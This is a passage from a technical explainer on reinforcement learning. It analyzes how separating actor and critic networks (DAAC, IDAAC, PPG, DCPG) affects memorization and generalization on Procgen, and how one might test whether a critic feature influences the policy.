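The visible layout doesn't show which level is longer. A critic that treats the two frames alike can do no better than predict the average, 9.64, and be off by about 0.125 each time. To do better, it has to distinguish the levels, which it can do from the background color alone. But color has no effect on length, so a critic that has learned to associate black with short levels will make mistakes on new ones. The policy doesn't need to distinguish the levels, since the best action is the same in both. Raileanu and Fergus call this the policy-value representation asymmetry.

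An error of 0.125 is small next to a reward of 10, so memorizing differences in length reduces the critic's error only slightly. Memorizing which levels the agent fails probably reduces it more. PPO averaged 7.3 on Ninja's training levels, so about a quarter of its episodes ended without the reward. If the agent reliably fails on certain levels, their value is near zero, and the critic can avoid an error of several points by recognizing those levels from their backgrounds.

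The argument also assumes that the agent sees only part of the level. If the whole level were on screen, the critic could estimate its length from the layout, and this would also work on new levels.

### How DAAC trains its two networks

In each round of DAAC, the policy plays 256 steps in each of 64 copies of the game. The value network, with parameters $\phi$, supplies the predictions that GAE turns into an advantage estimate $\hat A_t$ for every step. The policy network, with parameters $\theta$, then makes one pass over the data to maximize

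$$J_{\text{DAAC}} = L^{\text{CLIP}} + c_2\, S - \alpha_a L_A, \qquad L_A = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\left(\hat A_t - A_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right)^2\right].$$

The first two terms are PPO's clipped objective and its weighted entropy bonus, as before. $A_\theta$ is the output of the advantage head, which shares a trunk with the policy head and predicts the advantage of the action the agent took. Raileanu and Fergus tried six values for its weight $\alpha_a$ and chose 0.25. The value network trains for nine passes over the same data to predict the discounted rewards that followed each state.

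Like the auxiliary value head in PPG, the advantage head serves only to train the trunk. The policy update uses $\hat A_t$, which comes from the value network, and never $A_\theta$. Unlike PPG, DAAC has no separate auxiliary phase and never trains the policy network on value targets.

### What an advantage target leaves out

Suppose the Ninja agent stands still for one step and then plays perfectly. It reaches the goal one step late, so the advantage of standing still is

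$$\gamma V(s) - V(s) = -(1-\gamma)\,V(s),$$

or −0.0098 in the short level and −0.0095 in the long one. The gap between the levels shrinks from 0.25 to 0.00025, a thousandth of its former size. A network that minimizes squared error gains almost nothing by encoding it. When Raileanu and Fergus plotted the advantage of this do-nothing action for two such levels, both the true advantages and the ones their PPO agent estimated were nearly the same.

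Their claim that other actions lead to similar conclusions can't be true of an action that ends the episode. Walking into a bomb has $Q = 0$, so its advantage is $-V(s)$, which is −9.76 in one level and −9.51 in the other. The advantage therefore differs between the levels by as much as the value does. Agents often walk into bombs early in training but seldom do once they are competent, so they then seldom train on such cases.

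The critic's errors can also bring level-specific information into the targets. If the critic overrates a single state by $e$, the advantage estimate for every action taken there falls by $e$. This shift cancels on average in the policy loss, as it does for any baseline. It doesn't cancel in $L_A$, because the advantage head has to match the shifted target. For the head to do this, the trunk must encode something that distinguishes that state from others.

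So a critic that has memorized the training levels may help keep level-specific information out of the actor. If DAAC's critic couldn't distinguish the two Ninja levels at first, its prediction would have to rise in the short one and fall in the long one once they began to look different. The advantage estimates just before that point would be slightly too high in the short level and slightly too low in the long one, and the advantage head could lower its loss by learning the backgrounds. Nine passes of critic training probably reduce this problem.

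### IDAAC's discriminator

IDAAC adds a loss meant to keep the policy network from encoding a frame's position within its episode. Raileanu and Fergus reason that levels differ in length, so a network that can predict the number of remaining steps from a partial view must be relying on something specific to that level.

A small extra network, the discriminator $D$, receives the policy trunk's features $f_i$ and $f_j$ for two frames from the same episode. It outputs the probability that the first one it was given came earlier. If frame $i$ did come first, the discriminator's loss is

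$$L_D = -\log D(f_i, f_j) - \log\left[1 - D(f_j, f_i)\right],$$

which is low when the discriminator gets the order right whichever way round it receives the frames. Only the discriminator's parameters change in response. (The published equation has the features in the same order in both terms. Taken literally, it would reward a discriminator that always outputs 0.5, which contradicts the description in the text, so it is probably a misprint.)

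The policy trunk trains on a second loss, while the discriminator stays fixed:

$$L_E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D(f_i, f_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left[1 - D(f_i, f_j)\right].$$

The loss $L_E$ reaches its minimum of about 0.69 when the discriminator outputs 0.5, and rises to 1.20 when the discriminator is 90 percent confident in either direction. The policy network maximizes $J_{\text{DAAC}} - \alpha_i L_E$, which pushes it toward features that don't reveal the order. The value network trains as before.

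$L_E$ doesn't directly penalize features that stay constant throughout a level, because both frames come from the same episode and such features can't help the discriminator on their own. The plain black or blue background that serves as the cue in the Ninja example is one such feature, although Raileanu and Fergus note that backgrounds can vary within a level, and those variations would reveal the order of the frames. The loss also penalizes some useful information. In BigFish, the player's fish grows as it eats, so its size reveals which of two frames came first, but the policy needs that information to decide which fish it can safely approach.

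A discriminator stuck at 0.5 also doesn't prove that the features contain no information about the order, since a better discriminator might find some. Freezing the trunk and training a new discriminator would help check this, but Raileanu and Fergus report no such test. On Procgen they gave the adversarial loss a weight $\alpha_i$ of 0.001, the smallest they tried, so it put only light pressure on the trunk.

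### Scores on Procgen

Raileanu and Fergus used the usual easy setting, with ten runs per game. These are the average scores over all 16 games, with PPO set to 100 in each column:

| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Each column has its own baseline, so the higher numbers on the right don't mean that the agents play better on new levels. In Ninja, for example, DAAC averaged 8.8 on training levels and 6.8 on new ones.

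The average scores fit the argument fairly well. PPG, which trains its policy network to predict values, does best on the training levels, and DAAC does better on new ones. (Raileanu and Fergus write that their methods beat all the others on both, but PPG is ahead on the training levels in their table.) The most extreme case is Climber, where PPG scored 10.2 on the training levels and 2.8 on new ones, while DAAC scored 10.0 and 7.8.

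DAAC clearly works, but its results on individual games leave room for doubt about why. It beat PPG on new levels in 11 of the 16 games, but its average lead depends heavily on BigFish and Plunder. If each score is divided by PPO's, DAAC and PPG are about equal over the other 14 games. Raileanu and Fergus expect features that ignore the remaining time to help most when the agent sees only part of the level, has a goal to reach, and plays levels of varying length. But BigFish and Plunder show the whole playing field at once. CaveFlyer, where the agent flies through a cave to a goal, fits the description much better, yet DAAC scored 4.6 on new levels there, below PPO's 5.1.

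IDAAC's extra loss added only 1.4 points on new levels, while the standard deviation between runs was about 6. In Plunder, where a countdown bar reveals the order of any two frames, IDAAC averaged 23.3, compared with 20.7 for DAAC, 14.3 for PPG and 5.2 for PPO. These scores fit Nafi and colleagues' suspicion that a policy plays Plunder worse when it responds to the bar.

Raileanu and Fergus had found DAAC and PPG about equal on BigFish's training levels, but the later *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports average scores there of 18.4 for DAAC, 24.1 for PPG and 32.8 for DCPG. DCPG also does well on new levels, even though it preserves value predictions in the policy's trunk throughout training, so value information in the trunk evidently doesn't always harm generalization.

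DAAC and IDAAC also beat PPO and PPG on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a randomly chosen video playing in the background. Any link between the background and the reward is a coincidence of the training set, so these tasks are a purer test of whether an agent learns to ignore such coincidences.

### Putting value prediction back

To find out which part of DAAC mattered, Raileanu and Fergus trained two variants that bring value prediction back into the policy network. DVAC (decoupled value actor-critic) keeps the separate value network, but the policy network's extra head predicts value instead of advantage. AAC (advantage actor-critic) is PPO with a shared trunk and an added advantage head.

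| Agent | Separate value network | What the policy's trunk learns to predict, besides actions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | no | value |
| AAC | no | value and advantage |
| DVAC | yes | value |
| DAAC | yes | advantage |

DAAC did better than both variants on most games, on both training and new levels, and about as well as them on CaveFlyer and Maze. Each agent had five runs per game.

AAC's result is hard to interpret because sharing a trunk also prevents the critic from getting its nine passes over the data. The comparison between DAAC and DVAC is the best evidence that the choice of target matters, since both have a separate critic and only the head's target differs. DVAC also did worse than DAAC on the levels it trained on. Encouraging the policy to memorize levels should not have hurt it there, so value prediction must have interfered with learning in some other way as well.

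DVAC is also a weak version of value distillation. It has no penalty for changing the policy, and it trains on one fresh batch of 16,384 steps at a time, while PPG's distillation seems to need large, varied batches. DVAC's poor results are therefore little evidence about PPG.

Raileanu and Fergus did not test an important variant of DAAC, with separate networks and the same training schedule but no advantage-prediction head. They relied instead on the finding by Cobbe and colleagues that plain separate networks learn very badly on Procgen. Garcin and colleagues later ran this comparison, with the same number of passes and the same weight on the advantage loss, and found that advantage prediction "makes no noticeable impact" on performance. Much of DAAC's lead over PPO may therefore come from separating the networks and training the critic more.

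*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced DAAC and IDAAC, offers two guesses about why predicting advantages should help, but acknowledges that "we currently lack a firm theoretical argument for this." The advantage may be harder to predict by memorizing the length of an episode, or it may depend more on the underlying state of the game than on how the game looks.

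### Value loss and the time left in a level

If value prediction encourages memorization, a shared-trunk agent with a very accurate critic should do poorly on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels of each game. In most games, agents with higher value loss at the end of training also scored higher on new levels. In a single environment, by contrast, a more accurate critic usually makes policy updates less noisy and improves the agent.

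But the number of levels could explain both trends. Ten thousand levels are harder to memorize than 200, which raises the value loss, and the policy also learns to handle more situations from them. The correlation would appear even if the critic's features never influenced an action. A fair test would use the same levels and vary only the critic's accuracy.

DAAC comes closest to such a test. In slides for the paper, Raileanu and Fergus compare three agents on Ninja. PPO trained on 200 levels scored 5.9 on new levels with a value loss of 0.2, and PPO trained on 10,000 levels scored 8.8 with a loss of 0.3. DAAC, trained on 200 levels, scored 7.3 with a loss of 0.2. Evidently, a policy can generalize better than that of PPO trained on the same number of levels and still have an accurate critic, at least when policy and critic don't share a trunk.

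They plotted the predicted value through an episode to see what the critics had learned. With $k$ steps left, the value is $10 \times 0.999^k$, or roughly $10 - 0.01k$ for short levels, so an accurate prediction rises in almost a straight line. The predictions of PPO and PPG agents trained on 200 levels rose this way in levels of CoinRun, Ninja, Climber and Jumper, but those of a PPO agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't. The rise resembles the one Hilton and colleagues saw in a CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels, and it suggests that the critic had memorized how long each level takes. The value predicted by DAAC's critic rose in the same way, while the output of its advantage head had no clear trend.

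For a more direct check, Raileanu and Fergus measured the spread of predicted values over the first frames of 200 levels that every agent had trained on in Climber, Jumper and Ninja. In these games, the first frame shows almost nothing about how long or difficult a level will be, so a critic that can't recognize individual levels should assign them all about the same value. The spread was largest for agents trained on few levels and generally shrank as the number of training levels grew.

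This is good evidence that critics memorize, but the flat advantage curve is much weaker evidence about the policy network. Standing still in Ninja reduces the return by about 0.01 whether the goal is 5 steps away or 50, so an accurate advantage head would produce a flat line even if the trunk below it encoded the remaining time perfectly.

### What happens when the background changes

Raileanu and Fergus tested the effect of background changes in three games, Ninja, Jumper and Climber. They collected 1,000 frames from 20 training levels and made ten copies of each frame, changing only the background. They then measured how much the policy network's last features, the predicted value or advantage, and the action probabilities changed.

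The features of DAAC and IDAAC changed less than those of PPO and PPG trained on the same number of levels. Their predicted advantages also generally changed less than the other agents' predicted values, but advantages tend to be much smaller than values, so the comparison is uneven. The feature comparison may have the same problem, since a network with small activations will show small changes.

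PPO's features responded more strongly to the background, but the background's effect on action probabilities did not differ significantly between the agents. This would be expected if the extra sensitivity lay mostly in directions that don't affect the policy head's output. The result also weakens the claim that a shared trunk makes the policy depend on backgrounds.

Raileanu and Fergus consider the policy result inconclusive because some Procgen actions have identical effects. Ninja has two actions that move the agent right, so a policy that switches between them appears to change even though its behavior stays the same. Adding the probabilities of equivalent actions before comparing them would fix this problem. The frames also came from an ordinary PPO agent's play, so they may not include situations where a different policy would react to the background.

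### Two later uses of DAAC

*Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping for Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds on DAAC and gives the value network two outputs. One predicts the game's own rewards, and the other predicts those rewards plus a bonus for exploring. The average of the first output helps determine which of several exploration bonuses the agent receives next, so the critic affects the actor through part of its reward as well as through advantage estimates. A reading of the second output would not distinguish states that lead to points from states that are merely unfamiliar.

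The agent in *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* decides which of four optimization algorithms to run on a mathematical problem, and for how long. Its expected return depends strongly on how much of the computing budget remains, just as the value of a Ninja frame depends on the steps left. The paper adopts DAAC because a policy that shares the critic's detailed information about each training problem may overfit.

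Yet this agent's policy receives the fraction of the budget already used as an input. This makes sense because a broad search is most useful early on and a precise one near the end. IDAAC's extra loss would discourage the policy from using this input, since the budget fraction reveals which of two moments in a run came first. The remaining time can therefore be a distraction or a useful input, depending on the task. On unseen problems, the learned policy did better than any of the four algorithms alone, except at the smallest budgets, but that comparison doesn't isolate DAAC's contribution.

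### Reading the critic and the advantage head

Suppose an attribution shows that a blue background lowers a DAAC agent's value estimate. If the agent had a shared trunk, the policy head would have access to that feature. In DAAC, training pushes the policy network to encode the color only if it helps predict advantages or choose actions, so we learn very little about the policy from this finding. The same is true of a critic feature that tracks the time left. A feature that detects bombs is more likely to be in the policy network too, because the critic needs it to predict failure and the actor needs it to avoid the bomb.

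The policy may still use backgrounds, however, for reasons unrelated to the critic. DAAC's average score fell from 8.8 on training levels to 6.8 on new ones in Ninja, and from 5.2 to 3.3 in Heist. The critic takes no part in choosing actions, so the drop must come from how the actor responds to unfamiliar levels. The policy loss can itself reinforce a shortcut, such as jumping whenever a certain background pattern appears, if that happened to work in training.

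The advantage head is a safer source of evidence about the policy than a separate critic, since it reads the policy network's own features. But it only compares actions within a state. In any state, the true advantages average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities. Every action has an advantage of zero for an agent trapped in a pit it can't escape, and also for an agent that will get the coin whatever it does. The critic would give these two states very different values, but an accurate advantage head would output zero for every action in both, so it can't show which state the agent would rather be in.

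In a game without randomness, a researcher could recover some of this information, because

$$A(s,a) = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. Following a path and combining the advantages and rewards along it gives the difference in value between its ends. In practice the head's errors would add up along the way. When an ordinary wasted step in Ninja is worth 0.01, even small errors would soon swamp the result.

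The advantage head also becomes harder to interpret as the policy improves. If the agent chooses the best action 99 percent of the time and the only alternative has an advantage of −1, the best action has an advantage of about +0.01. The advantages largest in magnitude then belong to the actions the agent avoids, for which the head has had the fewest training examples.

Before comparing actions at all, a researcher should check how the code feeds the action to the head, which the paper's equations leave open. If the program simply appends the action to the features $h(s)$ and applies one linear layer, the output is

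$$A_\theta(s,a) = u \cdot h(s) + c_a.$$

The head's outputs for two actions then differ by $c_a - c_b$ in every state, so the head could never score jumping higher than walking when a bomb is near and lower when one isn't. A head with separate weights for each action doesn't have this limitation.

The advantage head's average prediction over actions should be zero. If it is consistently −2 in some state, either the head is inaccurate or the critic overestimated that state's value during training. In the second case, the policy network has learned to detect a situation in which the critic was wrong, and an attribution from the advantage head could show which features it uses to do so.

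## How different are actor and critic features when measured?

Raileanu and Fergus inferred what a policy network encodes mostly from its scores and from how it responded to new backgrounds. Garcin and colleagues measured the features directly. They found that when the actor and critic are separate networks, the critic's features contain much more information about which level the agent is in, while the actor's contain more about which action the agent takes. A separate actor also encodes more about value than a shared trunk does, even though the actor isn't trained with a value loss.

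### The assembly line

Garcin and colleagues use a toy task to explain why the two networks might need different features. An agent inspects the parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake. The episode ends when the agent accepts a defective part or when no parts are left. Levels differ in what the parts should look like, how many there are and what order they arrive in.

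They call a set of features optimal for a network if it allows the lowest possible loss and takes as few distinct values as possible. The actor needs only two values, "accept" and "reject". For the critic, suppose the reward is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake, with no discounting. A perfect agent earns 1 for every remaining part, so the value of a state is the number of parts left, whether or not the current part is defective. The critic's optimal features therefore encode only that number.

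An actor that received only this count would play badly. If five parts are left and half of all parts are defective, rejecting everything earns 2.5 on average, accepting everything earns 0.97, and perfect play earns 5. (Garcin and colleagues write that always rejecting is the best policy for an agent with these features, but this depends on the numbers. If only one part in ten were defective, accepting everything would earn 3.69 and rejecting everything 0.5.)

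They conclude that one trunk generally can't be optimal for both heads, partly because their definition of optimal requires the fewest possible values. A trunk that encoded both the count and the verdict would need ten values for a line of five parts, but it would let both heads perform perfectly. The example shows that sharing takes extra capacity, which is a problem only if the trunk lacks it.

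### Four kinds of information

The study compares features by their mutual information with other quantities. For two variables $X$ and $Y$, this is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Mutual information is zero if the variables are independent, and otherwise measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose the assembly line has two equally long and equally common levels, with defect rates of 10 and 40 percent. When the actor's feature is "reject", the probability that the agent is in the second level rises from 50 to 80 percent. Averaged over both verdicts, uncertainty about the level falls from 1 bit to 0.91, so the mutual information is 0.09 bits. Even the actor's optimal features can therefore carry a little information about the level.

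Garcin and colleagues measured four quantities. Here $Z$ stands for the features at one step and $Z'$ for those at the next.

| Quantity | What the features reveal | Optimal actor on the assembly line | Optimal critic on the assembly line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | which training level the agent is in | little | more, since only long levels have high counts |
| $I(Z;V)$ | the discounted reward the agent went on to collect | none needed | as much as possible |
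| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | the action taken between two steps | as much as possible | none needed |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | the features at the next step | none, if defects are independent | a lot, since the count falls by one each time |

The first quantity matters for generalization. If $Z_A$ are the actor's features, $|L|$ is the number of training levels and no state's value exceeds $D/2$ in size, the average drop in return from training levels to the full range of levels is at most

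$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)}.$$

In a game with a maximum return of 10, $D$ is 20. Features that perfectly identify each of 200 levels carry $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), so the drop can be at most 4.6 points. An actor with such features might still generalize well. The limit comes from an earlier result about the level information in the policy's action probabilities. The features can contain more level information than those probabilities, because the policy head may not use everything the features encode.

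### How the measurements worked

Garcin and colleagues trained PPO, PPG and DCPG on all 16 Procgen games at the easy setting, both with a shared trunk and with separate networks. They also trained all three algorithms on four robot control tasks in Brax, a physics simulator, with a distracting video playing over the image. All the Brax agents had separate networks, so shared and separate networks can be compared only on Procgen.

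After training, each Procgen agent played 65,536 more steps on its training levels, and the researchers sampled 4,096 of those steps. They recorded the trunk's output, which is the input to the heads. They measured value from the rewards that followed, not from the critic's predictions.

The estimator is based on which steps have similar features. To measure level information, for example, for each sampled step it finds the third-closest step from the same level, then counts how many steps from any level are at least as close. If the count is low, the features cluster by level and the estimate is high.

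### What changed when PPO's networks were separate

These are the changes for PPO on Procgen, relative to the features of a shared trunk:

| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Level identity | −20% | +35% |
| Value | +37% | +41% |
| Action between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| Next step's features | −96% | +324% |

Three of the rows match the assembly line example. Compared with a shared trunk's features, the actor's contain less information about the level and more about the action, and its features at one step contain almost no information about those at the next. The critic's features changed in the opposite direction on all three. The exception is value, which both networks encode more of than a shared trunk does.

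The training schedule may contribute to the difference, along with the different objectives. The separate critic made nine passes over each batch and the actor one, while the shared network made three. More passes over the same 200 levels give a network more chance to memorize them, so the schedule alone could raise level information in the critic and lower it in the actor. Garcin and colleagues found that extra gradient updates raise level information in PPG's actor.

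The schedule is unlikely to explain all of the differences, though. The critic trained the most but lost about half of its action information. In Brax, PPO's actor and critic each made one pass, and the study reports that they still specialized. Training a Procgen agent with equal numbers of actor and critic passes would show how much of the difference in level information comes from the objectives.

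The level row is the most useful for critic readings. If a separate PPO critic responds to something that identifies a level, such as a particular background, the actor is less likely to encode it than a shared trunk would be. This supports Raileanu and Fergus's claim that predicting value requires more level-specific information than choosing actions does.

### Why does a separate actor encode more about value?

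Garcin and colleagues consider two explanations. The critic's advantage estimates might train the actor to extract value information from an image better. Or the critic might influence which situations the agent gets into. If the images from those situations contain more information about value, the actor's features could too, even if the actor is no better at extracting it.

To distinguish the two, they divided the information in the features by the information in the observations $O$:

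$$C(Z;V) = \min\left(\frac{I(Z;V)}{I(O;V)},\,1\right).$$

The study uses "compression efficiency" for the share of available value information that a network extracts, though "extraction share" describes it better. The shared PPO trunk extracted 89.3 percent and the separate actor 90.1 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Since the features contained 37 percent more value information, the observations must have contained roughly a third more. The study concludes that the critic steers data collection and that the evidence seems to rule out knowledge transfer, at least in PPO.

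The second part of that conclusion is less certain than it looks. Features computed from an image can't contain more information than the image, but the estimator sometimes underestimates the information in an image, which consists of 12,288 numbers, and gives a share above 100 percent. The formula caps these shares at 100, which can hide large differences. In PPO, for example, the critic's features carried only about 42 percent as much action information as the actor's, yet the reported shares are 85.6 and 99.9 percent. The cap could also hide a real improvement in how well the actor extracts value information.

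Level information is a better test because the actor's shares are far below the cap. The shared trunk extracted 65.2 percent of it, the separate critic 88.4 percent and the separate actor 52.3 percent. If the critic's features were passing to the separate actor, we would expect the actor's share to rise from 65.2 percent toward the critic's, but it fell.

In one experiment, however, changing the critic's training did affect what the actor extracted. The researchers gave the critic alone an added objective called MICo, which arranges features so that the distance between two states reflects the difference in their values. The actor's share of level information rose from 52.3 to 60.4 percent, a statistically significant change, although the amount available in the observations hardly varied. This could have happened without any copying of features, because different advantage estimates may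 have made it more useful for the policy to distinguish levels.

Better play is an alternative to the steering explanation. The measured value is the reward the agent collected, which depends on how well it plays. A clumsy agent may die at random, so its future reward is hard to predict from its images, while a skilled agent's reward depends more on the visible layout. Separate PPO scored higher than shared PPO, and this alone could make its observations more informative about value. But adding MICo to the critic also usually raised the value information in observations, even though it generally lowered scores, so better play can't be the whole explanation.

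### How a critic can change what the agent sees

Garcin and colleagues attribute the steering to the critic's role as a baseline. A baseline cancels out of the average update, but it can still change individual updates and therefore the data the agent collects next.

Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between three actions that earn 1, 0.9 and 0.8. With no baseline, trying the worst action gives an update of +0.8, which makes that action more likely. Subtracting the value of 0.9 as a baseline changes the update to −0.1, which makes the action less likely. After this update, agents with and without the baseline have different policies, so they will collect different data.

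*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that this effect is separate from the usual reason for a baseline, reducing noise in the updates. It compares baselines set half a unit above and half a unit below the least noisy choice. The two produce equally noisy gradients but different learning curves. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analyzes how fast an action's probability approaches 1 if the policy keeps sampling that action. A value baseline slows this down because the value approaches the action's own reward as the probability rises. This shrinks the advantage, so the agent keeps trying alternatives for longer.

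Advantage estimates also depend on whether the critic can tell environments apart. Liu and colleagues trained simulated robots with ten different body masses, which the observations didn't directly include. A critic that didn't receive the mass as input gave advantage estimates that were too high for light robots and too low for heavy ones. Liu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting where a critic that can't distinguish environments keeps causing setbacks, using a separate baseline for each environment eventually makes every update favor the best action.

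These results make it credible that a separate critic changes the agent's experience, but they don't explain why the change would favor data that is informative about value, as Garcin and colleagues more specifically claim. Another of their results shows how little we understand this process. In PPO on Procgen, adding advantage prediction to the actor did not noticeably change scores, and adding MICo to the critic lowered them. Adding both raised scores sharply and reduced the value information in the observations. Garcin and colleagues suggest that the actor's extra task canceled the critic's bias in data collection.

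Mastikhina and colleagues have cleaner evidence on the effect of data collection, though it comes from SAC, an off-policy algorithm. They trained a full-sized actor on data collected by smaller actors, and it performed worse the smaller the collector was. In the reverse experiment, the smallest actor generally improved as more of its data came from a full-sized one. The small actors collected poor data partly because their critics underestimated values, so a critic can limit an actor through the data the actor collects, even when they share no features.

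### Value distillation and advantage prediction

Separation makes much less difference when the policy network also learns to predict value. These are the shares of available information, in percent, that each network extracted on Procgen:

| Agent | Actor: value | Actor: level | Critic: value | Critic: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, shared trunk | 89.3 | 65.2 | same trunk | same trunk |
| PPO | 90.1 | 52.3 | 93.7 | 88.4 |
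| PPO with advantage prediction | 96.9 | 53.2 | 96.7 | 89.3 |
| PPG, shared trunk | 85.9 | 70.0 | same trunk | same trunk |
| PPG | 94.1 | 75.5 | 99.2 | 81.6 |
| PPG with advantage prediction | 98.4 | 63.3 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| DCPG, shared trunk | 95.4 | 77.6 | same trunk | same trunk |
| DCPG | 92.3 | 76.4 | 99.5 | 81.7 |

In PPO with separate networks, the critic's share of level information is 36 percentage points above the actor's. The gap is 6 points in PPG and about 5 in DCPG, mainly because their actors extract much more level information. A level-specific feature in a PPG critic is therefore more likely to have a counterpart in the actor than one in a PPO critic.

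PPO with advantage prediction is nearly the same algorithm as DAAC, so the third row is relevant to Raileanu and Fergus's theory. The actor's level information was almost the same with the advantage head (53.2 percent) as without it (52.3 percent). Most of the drop from the shared trunk's 65.2 percent had already come with separating the networks and changing the training schedule. In PPG, where value distillation had put a lot of level information into the actor, advantage prediction lowered the share by 12 points but had no noticeable effect on scores.

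PPG is also a problem for the idea that level information in the actor is what hurts generalization. Its actor extracts far more of it than PPO's, yet PPG does better on new levels. To explain this, Garcin and colleagues split value information into two parts:

$$I(Z;V) = I(Z;V \mid L) + \left[I(Z;L) - I(Z;L \mid V)\right].$$

The first term is the information the features give about value once the level is known, which the paper calls level-invariant. The bracketed part is level-specific. On the assembly line, counting the remaining parts in the image is useful within any level, while recognizing level 7 and remembering that it is long helps only in level 7. The paper argues that distillation helps the actor if it adds level-invariant information and can cause overfitting if it adds level-specific information.

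This would explain why scores and value information rose only when distillation used large, varied batches. That experiment varied the amount of data in PPG's auxiliary phase from one to 32 times PPO's batch, with the same number of gradient updates. Level information in the actor rose mainly because of the extra updates that any distillation involves. But the study measured only the total, $I(Z;V)$, not its two parts.

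Results from other training tasks suggest that value has no special role in training the actor. Training DCPG's actor to predict the game's dynamics lowered its share of value information from 92.3 to 80.9 percent, yet this task tended to improve scores in both PPG and DCPG. Adding MICo to PPO's actor raised its value share to 98.6 percent and its level share to 84.7 percent, but MICo generally made agents worse. Slightly altering the training images improved all three algorithms while barely changing any of the four quantities, so these quantities must not capture everything that affects performance.

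### Limits of the measurements

High mutual information, like a successful probe, shows only that information is present. Much of what Garcin and colleagues found in the layer below the policy head may have no effect on the action probabilities. A simpler first check than an ablation would be to measure how much information the action probabilities contain about the level and the value, rather than measuring the whole layer.

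Two networks can also contain the same amount of information in different features. In CoinRun, coins and end walls appear together. A critic that detects only coins and an actor that detects only walls could have the same mutual information with value, but an attribution that highlighted the coin in the critic would be misleading about what the actor detects. So the similar value shares in PPO, 90.1 and 93.7 percent, don't imply that a value feature found in the critic also exists in the actor.

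The estimates are rough. A sample of 4,096 steps contains only about 20 per level. The method also uses ordinary distances between feature vectors, so a feature with small activations can have little effect on the estimate even if a head gives it a large weight. The researchers report that changing the number of neighbors or the distance measure made little difference. But their estimates of the information shared by consecutive game images are below about 1 nat, which is implausibly low for images that are usually almost identical. Comparisons between networks are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute amounts, and I would not read much into the exact sizes of the −96 and +324 percent changes.

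The agents were also small, with around a million parameters. Garcin and colleagues trained larger ones but report only their scores. If a shared trunk is a problem mainly because it lacks the capacity for both sets of features, the difference might shrink in much larger networks.

### Other measures and off-policy agents

Nobody seems to have repeated these measurements independently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, still cites the study as recent work on how actor and critic features specialize. A few other papers have compared the two networks in different ways.

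In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) tracked the rank of the features in separate PPO actor and critic networks, defined as the number of directions needed to account for 99 percent of the variation in the last hidden layer. During long training runs, the actor's rank eventually declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight setups with simulated robots. In the Atari game Phoenix, the actor's rank collapsed while the critic's was still high. All the units in the actor's last hidden layer had stopped responding, so the actor gave the same action probabilities in every state. A researcher who studied only the critic could easily miss this collapse.

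In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the critic's rank collapsed first. In most other environments, it fell only after the policy had begun to fail and rewards had become rarer. Rank counts the directions in a network's features without identifying them, so two networks with the same rank may still encode different things.

Garcin and colleagues left off-policy algorithms to future work, but Mastikhina and colleagues have one relevant result from SAC. The less pessimistic value estimates that helped their small actors also improved the rank of the critics' last hidden layer, while the rank of the actor's features showed no notable change. At least by this crude measure, an intervention on the critic can improve the policy without changing the actor's features in the same way.

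*A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Kachaev, Zelezetsky et al., 2025) tested sharing in TD3, another off-policy algorithm whose critic estimates $Q(s,a)$. The agents processed recent observations with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. When the actor's and critic's losses both trained a shared transformer, gradients grew to extreme values and performance collapsed. When only the actor's loss trained it, the agent did about as well as one with separate transformers.

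The critic in that second design used features that only the actor's loss had shaped, so those features must have contained enough information to estimate values. This reverses the arrangement in the image-based SAC agents described earlier, where only the critic trains the shared layers and the actor uses the resulting features. Both arrangements can work, which suggests that each network's features often contain much of what the other needs. The TD3 tasks were easier in this respect, however, because the observations were short lists of joint positions and speeds instead of images. Kachaev and colleagues compared only returns and gradient sizes, with three runs per agent, and didn't examine the features.

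None of these studies directly compares an actor's features with its critic's. A researcher could do so by running both networks on the same frames, fitting a linear map from the actor's features to the critic's, and measuring how much of the critic's variation the map reproduces on new frames. If they had found a buzzsaw detector in a separate critic, they could fit the map to that direction alone. A poor fit would suggest that the actor has no simple equivalent, while a good fit would identify a direction in the actor to ablate.

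## How can one test whether a critic feature drives the policy?

A linear map from the actor's features to the critic's can suggest where in the actor a critic feature might be, but researchers need to intervene to find out whether the actor uses it. They would first trace which loss trains which layers, then find the feature in the critic, look for it in the actor, and change it there. Finally, they would test the agent in situations that separate the feature from others that usually accompany it.

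### Tracing the losses

An agent's code is a better guide than its algorithm's name to whether the actor and critic share parameters. To find which parameters each loss affects, a researcher can run one batch through the agent, backpropagate the value loss alone and list the parameters with a nonzero gradient, then repeat this for the policy loss and every auxiliary loss. Comparing weights before and after an update is less reliable, because an optimizer with momentum or weight decay can change a parameter whose current gradient is zero.

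Agents with several training phases need a separate check for each phase. In single-network PPG, for example, the value loss trains the trunk only in the auxiliary phase. The researcher should also trace which layers feed each head, since a value head behind a stop-gradient still receives the trunk's output.

Any feature the critic takes from a layer that both heads read is also available to the actor, but the policy may not use it. If the networks share no layers, the actor may not represent the feature at all, so its presence there is only a hypothesis, as is its effect on the policy.

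### Finding the feature in the critic

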